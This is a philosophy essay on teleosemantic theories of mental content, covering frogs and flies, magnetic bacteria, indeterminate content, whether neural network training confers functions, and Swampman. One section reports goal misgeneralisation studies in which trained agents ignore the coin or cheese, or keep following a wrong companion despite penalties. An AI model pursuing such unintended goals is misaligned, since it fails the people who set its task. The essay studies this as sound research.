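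Neander's theory implies that B represents red, as Pietroski wants. Millikan accepts that B represents the absence of snorf and says we should not confuse the properties a state represents with those that cause it. A tortoise cannot see that something is nutritious, so if states could represent only their causes, it could never represent its food as food. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. But a desire to see red seems reason enough, and it predicts how the kimu will respond to the flag. The case is harder for Millikan than the frog case because the frog is at least looking at its food, whereas the absence of snorf has nothing to do with the red object that produces B.

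Neander has another argument for low content. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so it seems odd to say that it has made an error. Healthy people make errors too, but Neander attributes those to learning and inference, which the frog's reflex does not involve. This argument will not persuade anyone who accepts Papineau's account of false alarms, which allows a signal to be false without any malfunction. Neander's theory also leaves some room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a frog with a damaged thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. These are neither small dark moving things nor food, so the frog's state is wrong on either account of its content.

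### Flies that are always black dots

The frog's case combines three difficulties. Some properties may always have occurred together in the animal's past. Some candidate contents are nearer in the causal chain than others. Some descriptions of what the animal caught are more specific than others. An answer to one difficulty need not help with the rest.

Fodor's best-known objection to teleosemantics concerns properties that always occur together. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies were small moving black dots and all such dots were flies, so that the two descriptions were coextensive. Snapping at dots would then have caught just as many flies as snapping at flies. A network whose training photographs showed dogs only on grass would be in a similar position. Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction* quotes Fodor's verdict that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction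 problem".

Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that if selection favours frogs that catch flies, and the flies are black dots, then selection favours frogs that catch black dots. But it doesn't follow that selection favours them *for* catching black dots. A theory of content needs facts about what selection favours a trait for. Fodor thinks these facts depend on what would have happened if flies and black dots had not coincided, for example if most of the dots had been pellets, and he asks what could settle that.

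He contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for the market. The flowers that sell best may also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects them for their price, because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so it can't single out one of the two traits in this way.

A child's toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described in 1984 shows that there can be a fact about which of two coextensive properties was selected for, even when no mind does the selecting. As Artiga (2011) explains in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, the toy is a cylinder with three levels, and the holes between the levels get smaller towards the bottom. It contains small red balls, medium-sized blue ones and large yellow ones. After a shake, only the small red balls reach the bottom. In this toy all the small balls are red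 and all the red balls are small, but the balls got to the bottom because they were small. Small green balls would also have got there, and large red ones would not. Likewise, the heart both pumps and thumps, and there is a fact about which of these it was selected for.

This is a good answer to Fodor's general claim, because it shows that we can distinguish properties causally even when they always occur together. Many teleosemantic theorists have also used it to decide what the frog represents. They argue that if the dots had not been flies, the frog's mechanism would not have evolved, and that if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. They conclude that the frog represents flies.

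Artiga objects that the frog's case differs from the toy's. The colour of the balls had no effect, whereas being small and dark, being a fly and being nutritious all helped to explain how frogs got fed. The argument also has strange consequences. To decide between *fly* and *thing containing a certain protein*, we would have to imagine flies without the protein and ask what frogs would have evolved to eat. The answer might depend on whether other animals containing the protein were poisonous or too fast to catch, which seems irrelevant to what frogs represent now.

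*Darwin and Disjunction* replies differently to Fodor, arguing that a representational state counts as the solution to a problem of selection only under certain descriptions. Foraging theory depends on choosing the right descriptions. This favours *food* over *black dot*, at least for explaining how animals forage. Someone explaining how the frog's eye works can still prefer *black dot*.

### How specific is the content?

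Even if R represents food, it is unclear how much its content includes. A frog gained nothing from a fly that carried a fatal infection, or from a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. If R represents whatever had to be true for snapping to benefit the frog, it seems to mean *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on. Neander makes the same point about male hoverflies, which chase females. Only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs contributed to later generations. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that a male misrepresents the female he is chasing if she is infertile or a bat is about to eat her.

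Millikan replies that a state can represent only what the system that produces it can pick up, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries the information that a fly is uninfected. Martínez answers that such systems generally can pick up conditions like this in the relevant sense. If a state only has to make a condition more probable to carry information about it, a small dark moving dot carries information about uninfected food. Papineau's appeal to specific functions has a similar problem. Bergman asks why the mechanism's function should be to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog has the function of keeping poisonous ones out.

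The content may also become too general. Artiga reports that Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths argued that the reasoning that leads from *black dot* to *fly* can be taken further. If flies had not improved the frog's chances of survival and reproduction, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By that reasoning, R means *fitness-enhancing thing*, and so does every other representation that natural selection has produced.

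This difficulty would remain even if no two properties had ever been coextensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a population of antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form increased their oxygen uptake, which let them climb to higher ground, where they found better grass and became healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, and it likewise favoured the frog's mechanism for a series of effects.

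### Magnetic north or safe water?

Light from the fly reaches the frog's eye before anything happens in its brain, so the light is another candidate for what R represents. Millikan can exclude it because light does not feed frogs, and Neander can exclude it using the condition about means. Peter Schulte thinks Neander's principle is consistent with the rest of her theory but gives the wrong content in some cases, perhaps including smell.

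Dretske's magnetic bacteria raise the problem of near and distant links. Their tiny magnets align with the surrounding magnetic field, which normally points toward both the Earth's magnetic north and water without oxygen. A bar magnet changes only the surrounding field, so the bacteria's magnets still align with that field but no longer point to the Earth's magnetic north or to safe water. This can lead the bacteria to their deaths in oxygen-rich water.

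The Earth's magnetism is a more distant cause of the magnets' alignment, so it is related to the field around the bacterium much as a fly is related to the light it reflects. The oxygen-free water lies in the same direction but doesn't cause the alignment. Under Neander's condition about means, the magnets therefore can't represent the water, because they never responded to it. Under Millikan's theory they could, since following the magnets was useful when it led to such water. The two theories thus differ about the bacteria even if both can deal with near and distant causes.

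A second detector would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a bacterium could also find oxygen-free water by detecting reduced light. Dretske pointed out that its inner state might then have the function of indicating *magnetic north or reduced light*. His appeal to learning does not solve the problem for bacteria or for a frog's innate reflex.

Real magnetic bacteria are also more complicated than the example. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* describes samples that scientists took from a Cape Cod pond in the summers of 2003 to 2005. When oxygen levels were high, many of the bacteria swam towards magnetic south, which in the northern hemisphere leads up rather than down. The bacteria also look for a layer with the right oxygen level, so they apparently respond to oxygen itself. The purpose of the magnets is therefore less clear than the philosophical example suggests.

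### Is indeterminate content a defect?

Perhaps there is no single right answer about what the frog represents. Fodor thought this would be fatal to teleosemantics, because content would then depend on which of several descriptions of a function we choose. Goode and Griffiths accepted something close to that conclusion and thought it harmless. In their view, *moving black dot* suits neuroanatomy, *fly* suits ecology and *fitness-enhancing thing* suits population genetics. Artiga replies that if content depends on what an observer wants to explain, the theory is no longer an attempt to find content in nature.

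Bergman defends indeterminacy without making it depend on observers' interests. Each candidate for R's content corresponds to a real condition that helps explain why earlier frogs succeeded, and R has all of these contents. When a pellet produces R, the frog is right that something small, dark and moving is there and wrong that food is there.

Some kinds of indeterminacy would destroy meaning. Saul Kripke discussed the idea that a word's meaning comes from a speaker's intention to go on using it as before. This idea rules out no future use, because any use agrees with past use under some rule. The frog's case is different because nobody thinks that R represents pellets or distant helicopters. Bergman compares it to vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether a man with thin hair is bald, but "bald" clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair, and people communicate well with the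 word. If a sentence were indeterminate between *there is a fly over there* and *there is a small dark moving thing over there*, a talking frog could still act on it.

The comparison is imperfect, as Bergman admits. Some men are bald by any standard, but there might be no case in which R is correct on every candidate content, or none in which it is incorrect on every one. The frog's actual life includes plenty of both kinds of case. An ordinary edible fly satisfies all five contents in the table, and the frog's own leg satisfies none.

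Bergman's positive argument is that philosophers cannot agree on which content a good theory should predict, and that the best explanation is that there is more than one. Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, because people also disagree about questions that have a single right answer. But this disagreement has a pattern, which makes the argument stronger. People who want to explain what the frog does prefer high contents, while those who want to explain what it can tell apart prefer low ones, and no further fact about frogs seems likely to change either group's mind. For an animal with one state, one trigger and one response, several contents may well be correct.

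The main worry is that the indeterminacy will spread to human thought. A person surely can think that there is a fly on the table, rather than a small dark thing or some frog food. Bergman argues that even a simple teleosemantic theory gives determinate contents to states that take part in inference, as human beliefs do. Inference might matter because someone who picks up a pellet can conclude that it is small and dark but not food. That conclusion requires separate states for the separate properties, and the frog has only R. But inferences connect beliefs to other beliefs, and if each belief began with several contents, a defender would have to show how connecting them could leave each with only one.

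## Is training a neural network the right kind of selection?

The state that makes a frog snap has its function because of what similar states did for earlier frogs. A trained network has no such ancestors, but it has a history in which a huge number of small adjustments to its weights lowered its loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemantic theorists usually say that functions come from natural selection or "some other similar process", which leaves open how similar the process has to be.

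### Variants, rewards and slopes

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, as the ancestors of today's zebras differed in their stripes. Mutation produces variants regardless of their usefulness, and differences in reproduction then determine which variants become more common.

Gradient descent in its usual form adjusts a single network step by step. The slightly worse networks it could have produced never exist, so nothing outlives or outbreeds them. For this reason, one contributor to *optimisation selective versus predictive*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that gradient descent is a selective process.

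Learning from reward lies in between. In Garson's example, an infant discovers that a piercing cry attracts its father more reliably than a softer one. The infant produces both cries, and the tendency to produce the piercing one grows stronger than the other, although neither tendency has offspring. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way. An agent (here, a network that chooses actions) tries actions partly at random, and the program makes those that led to high rewards more probable. A network that learns from labelled photographs doesn't need to try anything. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 for a photograph with that label, the program raises the probability directly, even if the network has never chosen "dog".

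| Process | What varies | What does the sorting | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms in a population | Survival and reproduction | Inherited genes |
| Learning from reward | Actions the learner tries | The rewards that follow | Stronger or weaker tendencies |
| Gradient descent on labelled examples | Only the examples | The calculated slope of the loss | Adjusted weights |

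Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), regard training as a form of artificial selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to remain, much as traits that increase fitness are, and an arrangement's function is its role in minimising that error. The main difference they see from evolution is that mutation is random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower error. They don't think this matters, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

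Functions probably don't depend on variants arising at random. Neither Millikan's definition of function nor Neander's says where variants have to come from, and if most mutations had been useful, hearts would still be for pumping blood. A small change also makes gradient descent look much more like breeding. An engineer can make 100 copies of a network, alter each one slightly at random, and move the original towards the copies that scored best. With enough copies and small enough alterations, the average step points in nearly the same direction as the gradient. Since functions depend on history in these theories, a theorist could still insist that only the network trained with competing copies has them, but would have to explain why that part of the history matters.

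The appeal to a goal is weaker, because a ball rolling into a valley also moves downhill at every moment, yet reaching the bottom is not the ball's function. Similarly, two processes can share a mathematical form without both producing functions. This caution applies to Grimmer's comparison, which models evolution as a climb up a changing fitness landscape and matches one evolutionary pressure, towards learning quickly in childhood, with an objective from machine learning.

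On the etiological account, an item has a function if it is there because of something it did. Training meets this condition better than the rolling ball does. Consider a unit that just adds up its weighted inputs, and suppose its loss is half the squared difference between its output and a target. Gradient descent then changes each weight by

*η* × (target − output) × *x*,

where *x* is the input on that connection. If *x* was 0, the connection passed nothing on and its weight stays the same. If the connection passed on a signal, and more of that signal would have brought the output closer to the target, the weight goes up. So the present size of the weight partly reflects what the connection did on earlier occasions. The ball has no parts that are there because of what they did.

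### Lasting without reproducing

The theory of function that seems best suited to networks doesn't require copying. In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) proposed that a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Neurons in the hippocampus don't have offspring, but one may outlast another because of its shape or connections. The older theory, which required copying, was attractive because it explained why a trait is there while allowing the trait to malfunction. Garson argues that the broader theory does both, so requiring copying is arbitrary.

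The difficulty is that many things outlast others without having functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock has malfunctioned if it erodes. Garson first answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's prospects, and that one rock on a beach does not affect how fast the others erode. Critics replied with cases in which rocks do affect one another. Neander suggested a pile in which hard rocks grind down softer ones, Peter Schulte a rockfall, and Brandon Conley a rock tumbler, in which every rock can strike every other.

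Schulte thought the rocks did not compete, because in competition one individual harms another's chances by the same behaviour that improves its own. A hard rock does not improve its own chances by grinding down a soft one. Garson's revised definition requires that members of the same type use common resources and, by doing so, help or hinder one another's use of them. Animals around a pool meet this condition whether they crowd each other out or help each other reach the water.

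Ordinary training does not remove any weights, so it isn't obvious what it retains. (Engineers do sometimes delete the least useful connections, which is closer to what happens to Garson's neurons.) The theory fits an agent's tendencies better. The probabilities of its possible actions add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Calling a share of probability a resource stretches the term somewhat, but so does applying it to the infant's cries, which Garson clearly means to include.

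Conley prefers to keep the older theory and use Millikan's derived functions. A synapse that survives pruning can get its function from the mechanism that prunes synapses, as a chameleon's colour gets its function from the camouflage system. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff reports Garson's opposing view that Millikan's theory cannot capture the products of neural selection or behavioural conditioning.

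The mechanism that produces a network's weights is the training program. Engineers keep copying gradient descent from one project to the next because it lowers losses, so on Millikan's account it has that function in the way a tool does, and the weights it produces have derived functions. Shea's theory assigns functions to the network more directly, because it treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. A classifier now labels photographs of dogs "dog" partly because of what followed when it gave, or failed to give, that label in training. Neander's 1991 definition excludes networks because it mentions genes and inclusive fitness, but she wrote it for the parts of organisms.

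### Weights, activations and by-products

If training does confer functions, it is not obvious what receives them. Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to arrangements of weights, but they think activations are the states that refer to things and can be true or false. An activation lasts for a single calculation and doesn't itself go through training. Derived functions help here too, because the weights have the function of producing activations that suit the input, and each activation gets its function from the weights, even when the input is a photograph the network has never processed.

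The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and many different settings of the weights would produce the same outputs, so one could also say that training favours a disposition to label photographs correctly, however the network does it. The same is true of evolution, since a zebra's survival doesn't depend on which pigments make up its stripes. But a teleosemantic theory has to assign functions to the inner steps as well as to the final behaviour. To do that, a theorist has to show that a particular inner state helped to produce the outputs that lowered the loss.

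This requirement excludes some by-products. Suppose state D in the dog classifier also occurs in response to mops. If the training photographs included no mops, this response never affected the loss, so responding to mops isn't D's function, and D is in error when a mop causes it. Or suppose a pattern in the network varies with the make of camera but has no effect on the output. Changing the weights that produce only this pattern would not change the loss, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. The pattern is a by-product, like the thumping of the heart, even if an experimenter can easily detect it.

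Selection history is much easier to study in a neural network than in an animal such as a frog. Biologists usually have to infer which effects mattered in an animal's past, but an engineer can record a whole training run, calculate how much each example changed each weight, and repeat the run without some of the examples.

Having a function does not guarantee content about the outside world. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm for producing word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a network. It treats embeddings as what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe something and direct a response. On this analysis, embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. Whether language models represent more than this depends on what their training selects for.

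*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general doubt. It accepts that natural selection itself involves no representation, but argues that selection can fix a state's content only if something downstream already uses the state in an organised way. Teleosemantics does not explain how that use first arises. A neural network's weights usually start out random, so its later layers at first make no organised use of the earlier ones. Each step of training then adjusts all the layers together, so the layers that produce a state develop alongside the layers that use it. That seems a fair account of how organised use could arise by degrees, though it doesn't establish when in training the first state with content appears.

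### Two inputs that always come together

An effect can contribute to lower loss throughout training and still leave it unclear what a state represents. Suppose that a unit has two inputs. Input *x*₁ is 1 if a photograph contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ does the same for grass. In the training set every dog stands on grass, and the other photographs contain neither. The output is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

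and the target is 1 for photographs of dogs and 0 for the rest. Both weights start at 0, and *η* is 0.1. For the first dog the output is 0, which is 1 too low, so each weight rises by 0.1. For the second dog the output is 0.2, so each weight rises by 0.08.

| Dogs so far | Dog weight, *w*₁ | Grass weight, *w*₂ | Output for a dog on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
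| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.488 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.988 |

Both weights approach 0.5, and the program never raises the dog weight more than the grass weight at any step. After training, a dog on sand and an empty lawn each give an output of 0.5. The unit therefore needs both a dog and grass to count as active if the threshold is 0.6, but only one of them if it is 0.4. Both thresholds give the right answer for every training photograph, so even a complete record of the training leaves *dog*, *grass*, *dog on grass* and *dog or grass* as candidates for what the unit represents.

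Sober's toy does not help with this case, because the grass input, unlike the colour of the balls, contributed half of every correct answer. The same problem arises when properties always occurred together in an animal's past, but here we can calculate how much each input contributed.

Different starting weights would give a different result. If the dog weight starts at 0.6 and the grass weight at 0, the output for a dog on grass is 0.4 too low, and training raises each weight by 0.2. The unit ends up with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so it responds much more strongly to dogs than to grass. But because training added the same amount to both weights, it only preserved a difference that was there by chance at the start, and it would have preserved one in favor of grass just as well. An etiological theorist therefore can't say that training selected the unit for detecting dogs rather than grass,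 even though an engineer who tests the finished unit might reasonably call it a dog detector.

The head start also makes the grass weight 0.2 instead of 0.5, because less error remains to correct. In that respect the two weights are a little like Garson's animals at the pool.

A few photographs of dogs on sand would change the training history. When both weights are 0.5, such a photograph gives an output of 0.5, so the dog weight rises to 0.55 and the grass weight stays the same. The next photograph of a dog on grass gives 1.05, which is slightly too high, so both weights fall by 0.005. Only a dog weight of 1 and a grass weight of 0 fit both kinds of photograph, and training approaches these values, though more slowly if dogs on sand are rare. The history then provides a reason to say that the unit has the function of responding to dogs.

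### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports the best-known real case. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened much less often when the coin had been placed at random in even a few per cent of the training levels, as the example of the dogs on sand suggests.

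The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. On that description, the agent had learned to aim for the end of the level instead of the coin.

Teleosemantics allows another description. The agent was rewarded for touching the coin, not for reaching the end of the level. Millikan could say that the state guiding the run represents where the coin is, because running right brought a reward only when there was a coin there. On that account, the state was false after the researchers moved the coin. Neander could say that the state was correct because it responds to the end of the level. The agent runs to the same place on either account, just as the frog snaps at the pellet whether its state means *food* or *small, dark, moving thing*. Bergman would presumably say that the state has both contents and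 that nothing in the agent's history decides between them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) later described similar behaviour in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The agent trained alongside an expert that always got the order right, and it learned to follow its companion. When the researchers replaced the expert with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following despite being penalised.

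In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese's position, and by altering them they could partly control where the agent went. The network therefore did not respond to cheese and corner as one thing, even though the two had coincided in training. A history that fails to separate two properties can still produce a network with a separate state for one of them, which no one has claimed about the frog's R.

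### What the designers had in mind

The designers of the CoinRun agents wanted them to get the coin, and the designers of a dog classifier want it to find dogs. If a network's functions are the ones its designers intend, the uncertainty about coins and grass disappears. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that networks go through selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because so many design choices go into making them.

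But on this view the network is like the drinks machine, and its content is derived. Garson adds that basing teleosemantics on functions of this sort would be circular, since intentions already have content.

Human involvement in training doesn't have to lead to this conclusion. Garson distinguishes a process of selection that involves minds from a function that depends on what anyone now thinks or wants. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for the way they respond to sheep, but nobody supposes that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is about the sheep only because shepherds interpret it that way. The drinks machine's state Q changed content when its owners moved it to Panama. By contrast, if a company started selling its dog classifier as a lawn finder, customers would read the output differently, but D's contribution to the loss during training would stay the same. To the extent that D's content depends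 on that contribution, it does not depend on current interpretation.

Functions based on training are less determinate than functions based on the designers' intentions. If dogs and grass always appeared together in training, the training history doesn't pick out dogs, whereas the designers' intentions do. A network could also have one function because of what its designers wanted and a different one because of how they trained it. Garson accepts that one thing can have conflicting functions. His example is the brain's reward system, which evolved to make us pursue things like food and sex but may, through learning, acquire the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both.

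Dretske's *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) considered machines in light of his theory of learning. According to a reply, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), he assumed that a state can govern behaviour because of its content only if the system acquired the state through appropriate interaction with its environment. His account of the kitten suggests why. The kitten came to climb when X occurs because X had indicated dogs, whereas if a programmer writes the instruction to climb whenever X occurs, the programmer's knowledge of what X indicates explains the connection.

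The reply distinguishes acquiring a new representational state from having a state that later becomes representational. Engineers might load a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular contents once it starts interacting with its surroundings. The engineers would then have made the states without giving them content.

Training seems to meet Dretske's demand better than programming does, because nobody used knowledge of what D indicated to connect it to the label "dog". It is less clear whether a classifier interacts with its environment. It works through a fixed set of photographs, and nothing it does affects which photograph comes next. The CoinRun agent changes its situation with every jump, although its environment is a game.

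### Would a thermostat qualify?

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, objects that their condition would also cover a PID controller. This is a common device that can, for example, keep an oven at a set temperature. It calculates the heating power from the gap *e* between the set temperature and the measured one:

power = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂ × (the sum of *e* over time) + *K*₃ × (the rate at which *e* is changing).

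An engineer tunes the controller's three constants until the oven heats up quickly without overshooting. As with a network, the controller's inner states are there because they guide successful behaviour, and a human judges the success. Kryszak asks whether it can matter that the engineer understands the tuning process almost completely and the training process hardly at all.

Before anyone tuned the controller, a designer had already connected it to a thermometer and chosen one quantity to stand for the gap. Tuning only changes how strongly the controller responds to that quantity. If the quantity has content, the content may well come from the designer, as Q's does. Training a network on photographs, by contrast, can create both the states that correlate with dogs and the use that later layers make of them.

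This answer doesn't cover a thermostat that learns. Some home thermostats learn how fast the house warms up so that they can switch the heating on at the right time in the morning. Such a device stores a number that varies with the house's insulation, and it settled on that number because doing so made the heating more accurate. It seems to meet all of Shea's conditions: it achieves its outcome in a range of circumstances, feedback has stabilised that outcome, and a correlation between an inner state and the world explains the success. The number can also be wrong, for instance on the first cold morning after somebody insulates the loft.

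A defender of these theories should probably accept that the thermostat's number represents how quickly the house warms up. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly allow that a Roomba may satisfy some of the conditions for representation to some degree, and say that language models satisfy them to a higher degree. Accepting this about the thermostat isn't absurd, since having a state with content does not make it a believer. But it makes going through the right kind of selection a fairly modest achievement for a network, because a thermostat can do it too.

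## Can a system without a history have contentful states?

If the right kind of selection can give even a thermostat a state with content, could a system have such states without any selection? Philosophers usually discuss this question through a story Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

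Davidson denied that Swampman has any thoughts. It appears to recognise Davidson's friends, but it can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone.

Teleosemantic theories also imply that a system without a history has no contentful states, because its parts have no functions. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but it isn't there because earlier hearts did, so on the etiological account pumping is not its function. Millikan (1996) remarks in *On Swampkinds* that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking is. State X in Swampman likewise has no function to perform or fail at, so it is neither true when a dog causes it nor false when a fox does.

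Fodor's theory, by contrast, implies that if Davidson's X means *dog*, Swampman's does too, because asymmetric dependence concerns how causal links depend on one another now. Under a requirement Fodor later dropped, that dogs have actually caused X, Swampman's X would not have meant *dog* until he met one.

Most people's first reaction favours Fodor. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, admits that it seems odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* borrows Shylock's speech to express the intuition: "If you tickle him, does he not laugh?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consciousness makes the intuition harder to give up. If Swampman has a sensation of red, presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that is a state with content. Dretske replied that conscious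 experience also depends on more than a creature's present physical state, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious creature must have states with content. Consciousness cannot support the intuition for a network that nobody takes to be conscious.

### Accepting that Swampman has no thoughts

Millikan accepts that Swampman, who has no history, has no contentful states, and argues that this is less strange than it sounds. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection keeps removing harmful variants. Psychologists can generalise about people for the same reason. Davidson resembles other people because of this shared history, but Swampman resembles Davidson only because their molecules match. No single reason explains why Swampman and other people are all alike, so in Millikan's view no scientific kind includes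 them all except *physical object*.

Papineau compares Swampman with XYZ, the imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water. XYZ wouldn't be water, because investigation has shown that water is H₂O. If investigation shows that representation consists in a history of selection, Swampman is a fake thinker in the same way.

Peter Schulte objects that the two cases differ. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does. Water also covers 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, but nobody thinks this makes it water, because it doesn't explain how water behaves. A history of selection likewise seems unable to explain what Davidson's inner states do, since Swampman's do the same things without one.

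Papineau answers that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features go together across its members, not how each member works. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and can swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. Systems that represent also tend to share features, such as recognising one thing from many different stimuli and adjusting their responses through learning. Similar selective pressures explain the similarities, rather than common descent, since eyes evolved separately dozens of times.

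This is a good reply to Schulte, because it shows how history could define a kind without explaining each member's behaviour. But it doesn't show that a kind defined by history is the only one worth calling representation. Papineau himself allows that philosophers can usefully analyse representation through functions with no historical basis.

### Does an imaginary case matter?

Papineau had earlier taken a softer position in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), where he argued that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection". On this view, teleosemantics is a theory of what constitutes representation in the actual world, where there are no swamp creatures. Swampman might have beliefs, but that would not refute the theory, just as an imaginary liquid does not refute chemistry. Papineau concedes that this reply would fail if many such creatures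 actually existed.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore restates the objection using only real organisms. One possible example is a trait that has just arisen by mutation, before selection has acted on it. But Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, points out that a defender of teleosemantics can usually find some older mechanism from which the new trait derives a function.

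Richmond prefers to keep the Swampman example and change the argument. Suppose someone sends Swampman to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, without telling either laboratory which one it has. Both laboratories would build equally good models of their subject's memory and navigation, and would describe his inner states as representations. Richmond compares this with removing part of an animal's brain. If the animal then performs a task just as well and in the same way, it wasn't using that part for the task. Likewise, if explanations that mention representations work just as well without a history of selection, they don't rely on one.

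The argument doesn't assume that Swampman represents anything, so Millikan's point about kinds doesn't answer it. Someone might object that the laboratories are explaining successful behaviour, and that Swampman can't succeed at anything without functions. Richmond replies that scientists can describe an animal as finding its way more often than chance would allow, whatever its ancestors did. That seems right for questions about how a capacity works, but Richmond leaves aside the question of how the capacity arose, to which history plainly matters.

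### How soon could content arrive?

Shea's answer lies between these positions. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that a newly created Swampman's states have no settled content, but thinks they can acquire content as Swampman learns from feedback and its successful behaviour becomes stable. Davidson, too, thought that Swampman needed only time to acquire the right causal history.

This makes the verdict easier to accept, since Swampman might have a few contentful states within hours. But Richmond can reply that scientists could study him sooner, and their explanations would presumably work as well in the first minute as they would later. Richmond also asks what millions of years of evolution add if a morning's learning is enough for content. Shea can answer that evolution and learning are alternative sources of function and that either is enough, but he still has to account for the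 first minute, before Swampman has had time to learn.

### Functions without a past

Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but deny that functions depend on history. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. So Swampman's heart has the function of pumping as soon as it exists, because pumping would help keep him alive. Gualtiero Piccinini takes functions to be regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, development and reproduction.

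Buckner's forward-looking theory makes a state's content depend on the agent's ability to detect its own errors when its predictions fail, and so to represent the same thing better in future. Suppose a fox causes state X in Swampman, X leads him to expect a bark, and the fox screams instead. If he would then stop applying X to foxes, X can mean *dog* even though a fox caused it. Swampman has this ability from the start, so the theory seems to give him content at once.

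All of these theories depend on what a system would do in circumstances it may never encounter, and Millikan doubts that anyone can say which circumstances count. Swampman's actual encounters are a poor guide, since he may never come across molybdenum and may mistake his wife's sister for his wife. But if every possible encounter counts, then encounters with convincing look-alikes who live in Australia count too, as do encounters at a magicians' convention.

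*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) turns this difficulty into a dilemma. One of its targets is Timothy Schroeder's theory, on which a state represents something only if the system that produces it would change it when it failed to match the world. If this depends on what would happen in the system's actual circumstances, a blindfold would deprive visual states of content, because nothing would correct them. Yet people in the dark can still have visual images and hallucinations. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal so sheltered that nothing it does affects its fitness.

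The alternative is to ask what would happen in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water if unwrapped. For a visual system, standard conditions include healthy eyes, intact nerves and enough light. Hundertmark argues that these conditions amount to the system working as designed, and that in biology design means a history of selection.

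Piccinini may escape the dilemma, because on his view functions depend on what a type of trait regularly does, not on what a single heart or eye would do. But Swampman's heart then has a function only if it counts as a heart, and Hundertmark doubts that such a theory handles Swampman any better. The second half of the dilemma is less secure than the first, since the standard conditions for dissolving sugar don't involve history, and someone might find an account of the standard conditions for eyes that doesn't either. Hundertmark claims only that ahistorical theorists need to provide one.

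### Five ways to get a network

A neural network, unlike a brain, can be copied with a single command. Being a copy doesn't make a network a Swampman, because the copy matches the original as a result of being made from it, whereas Swampman matches Davidson by coincidence.

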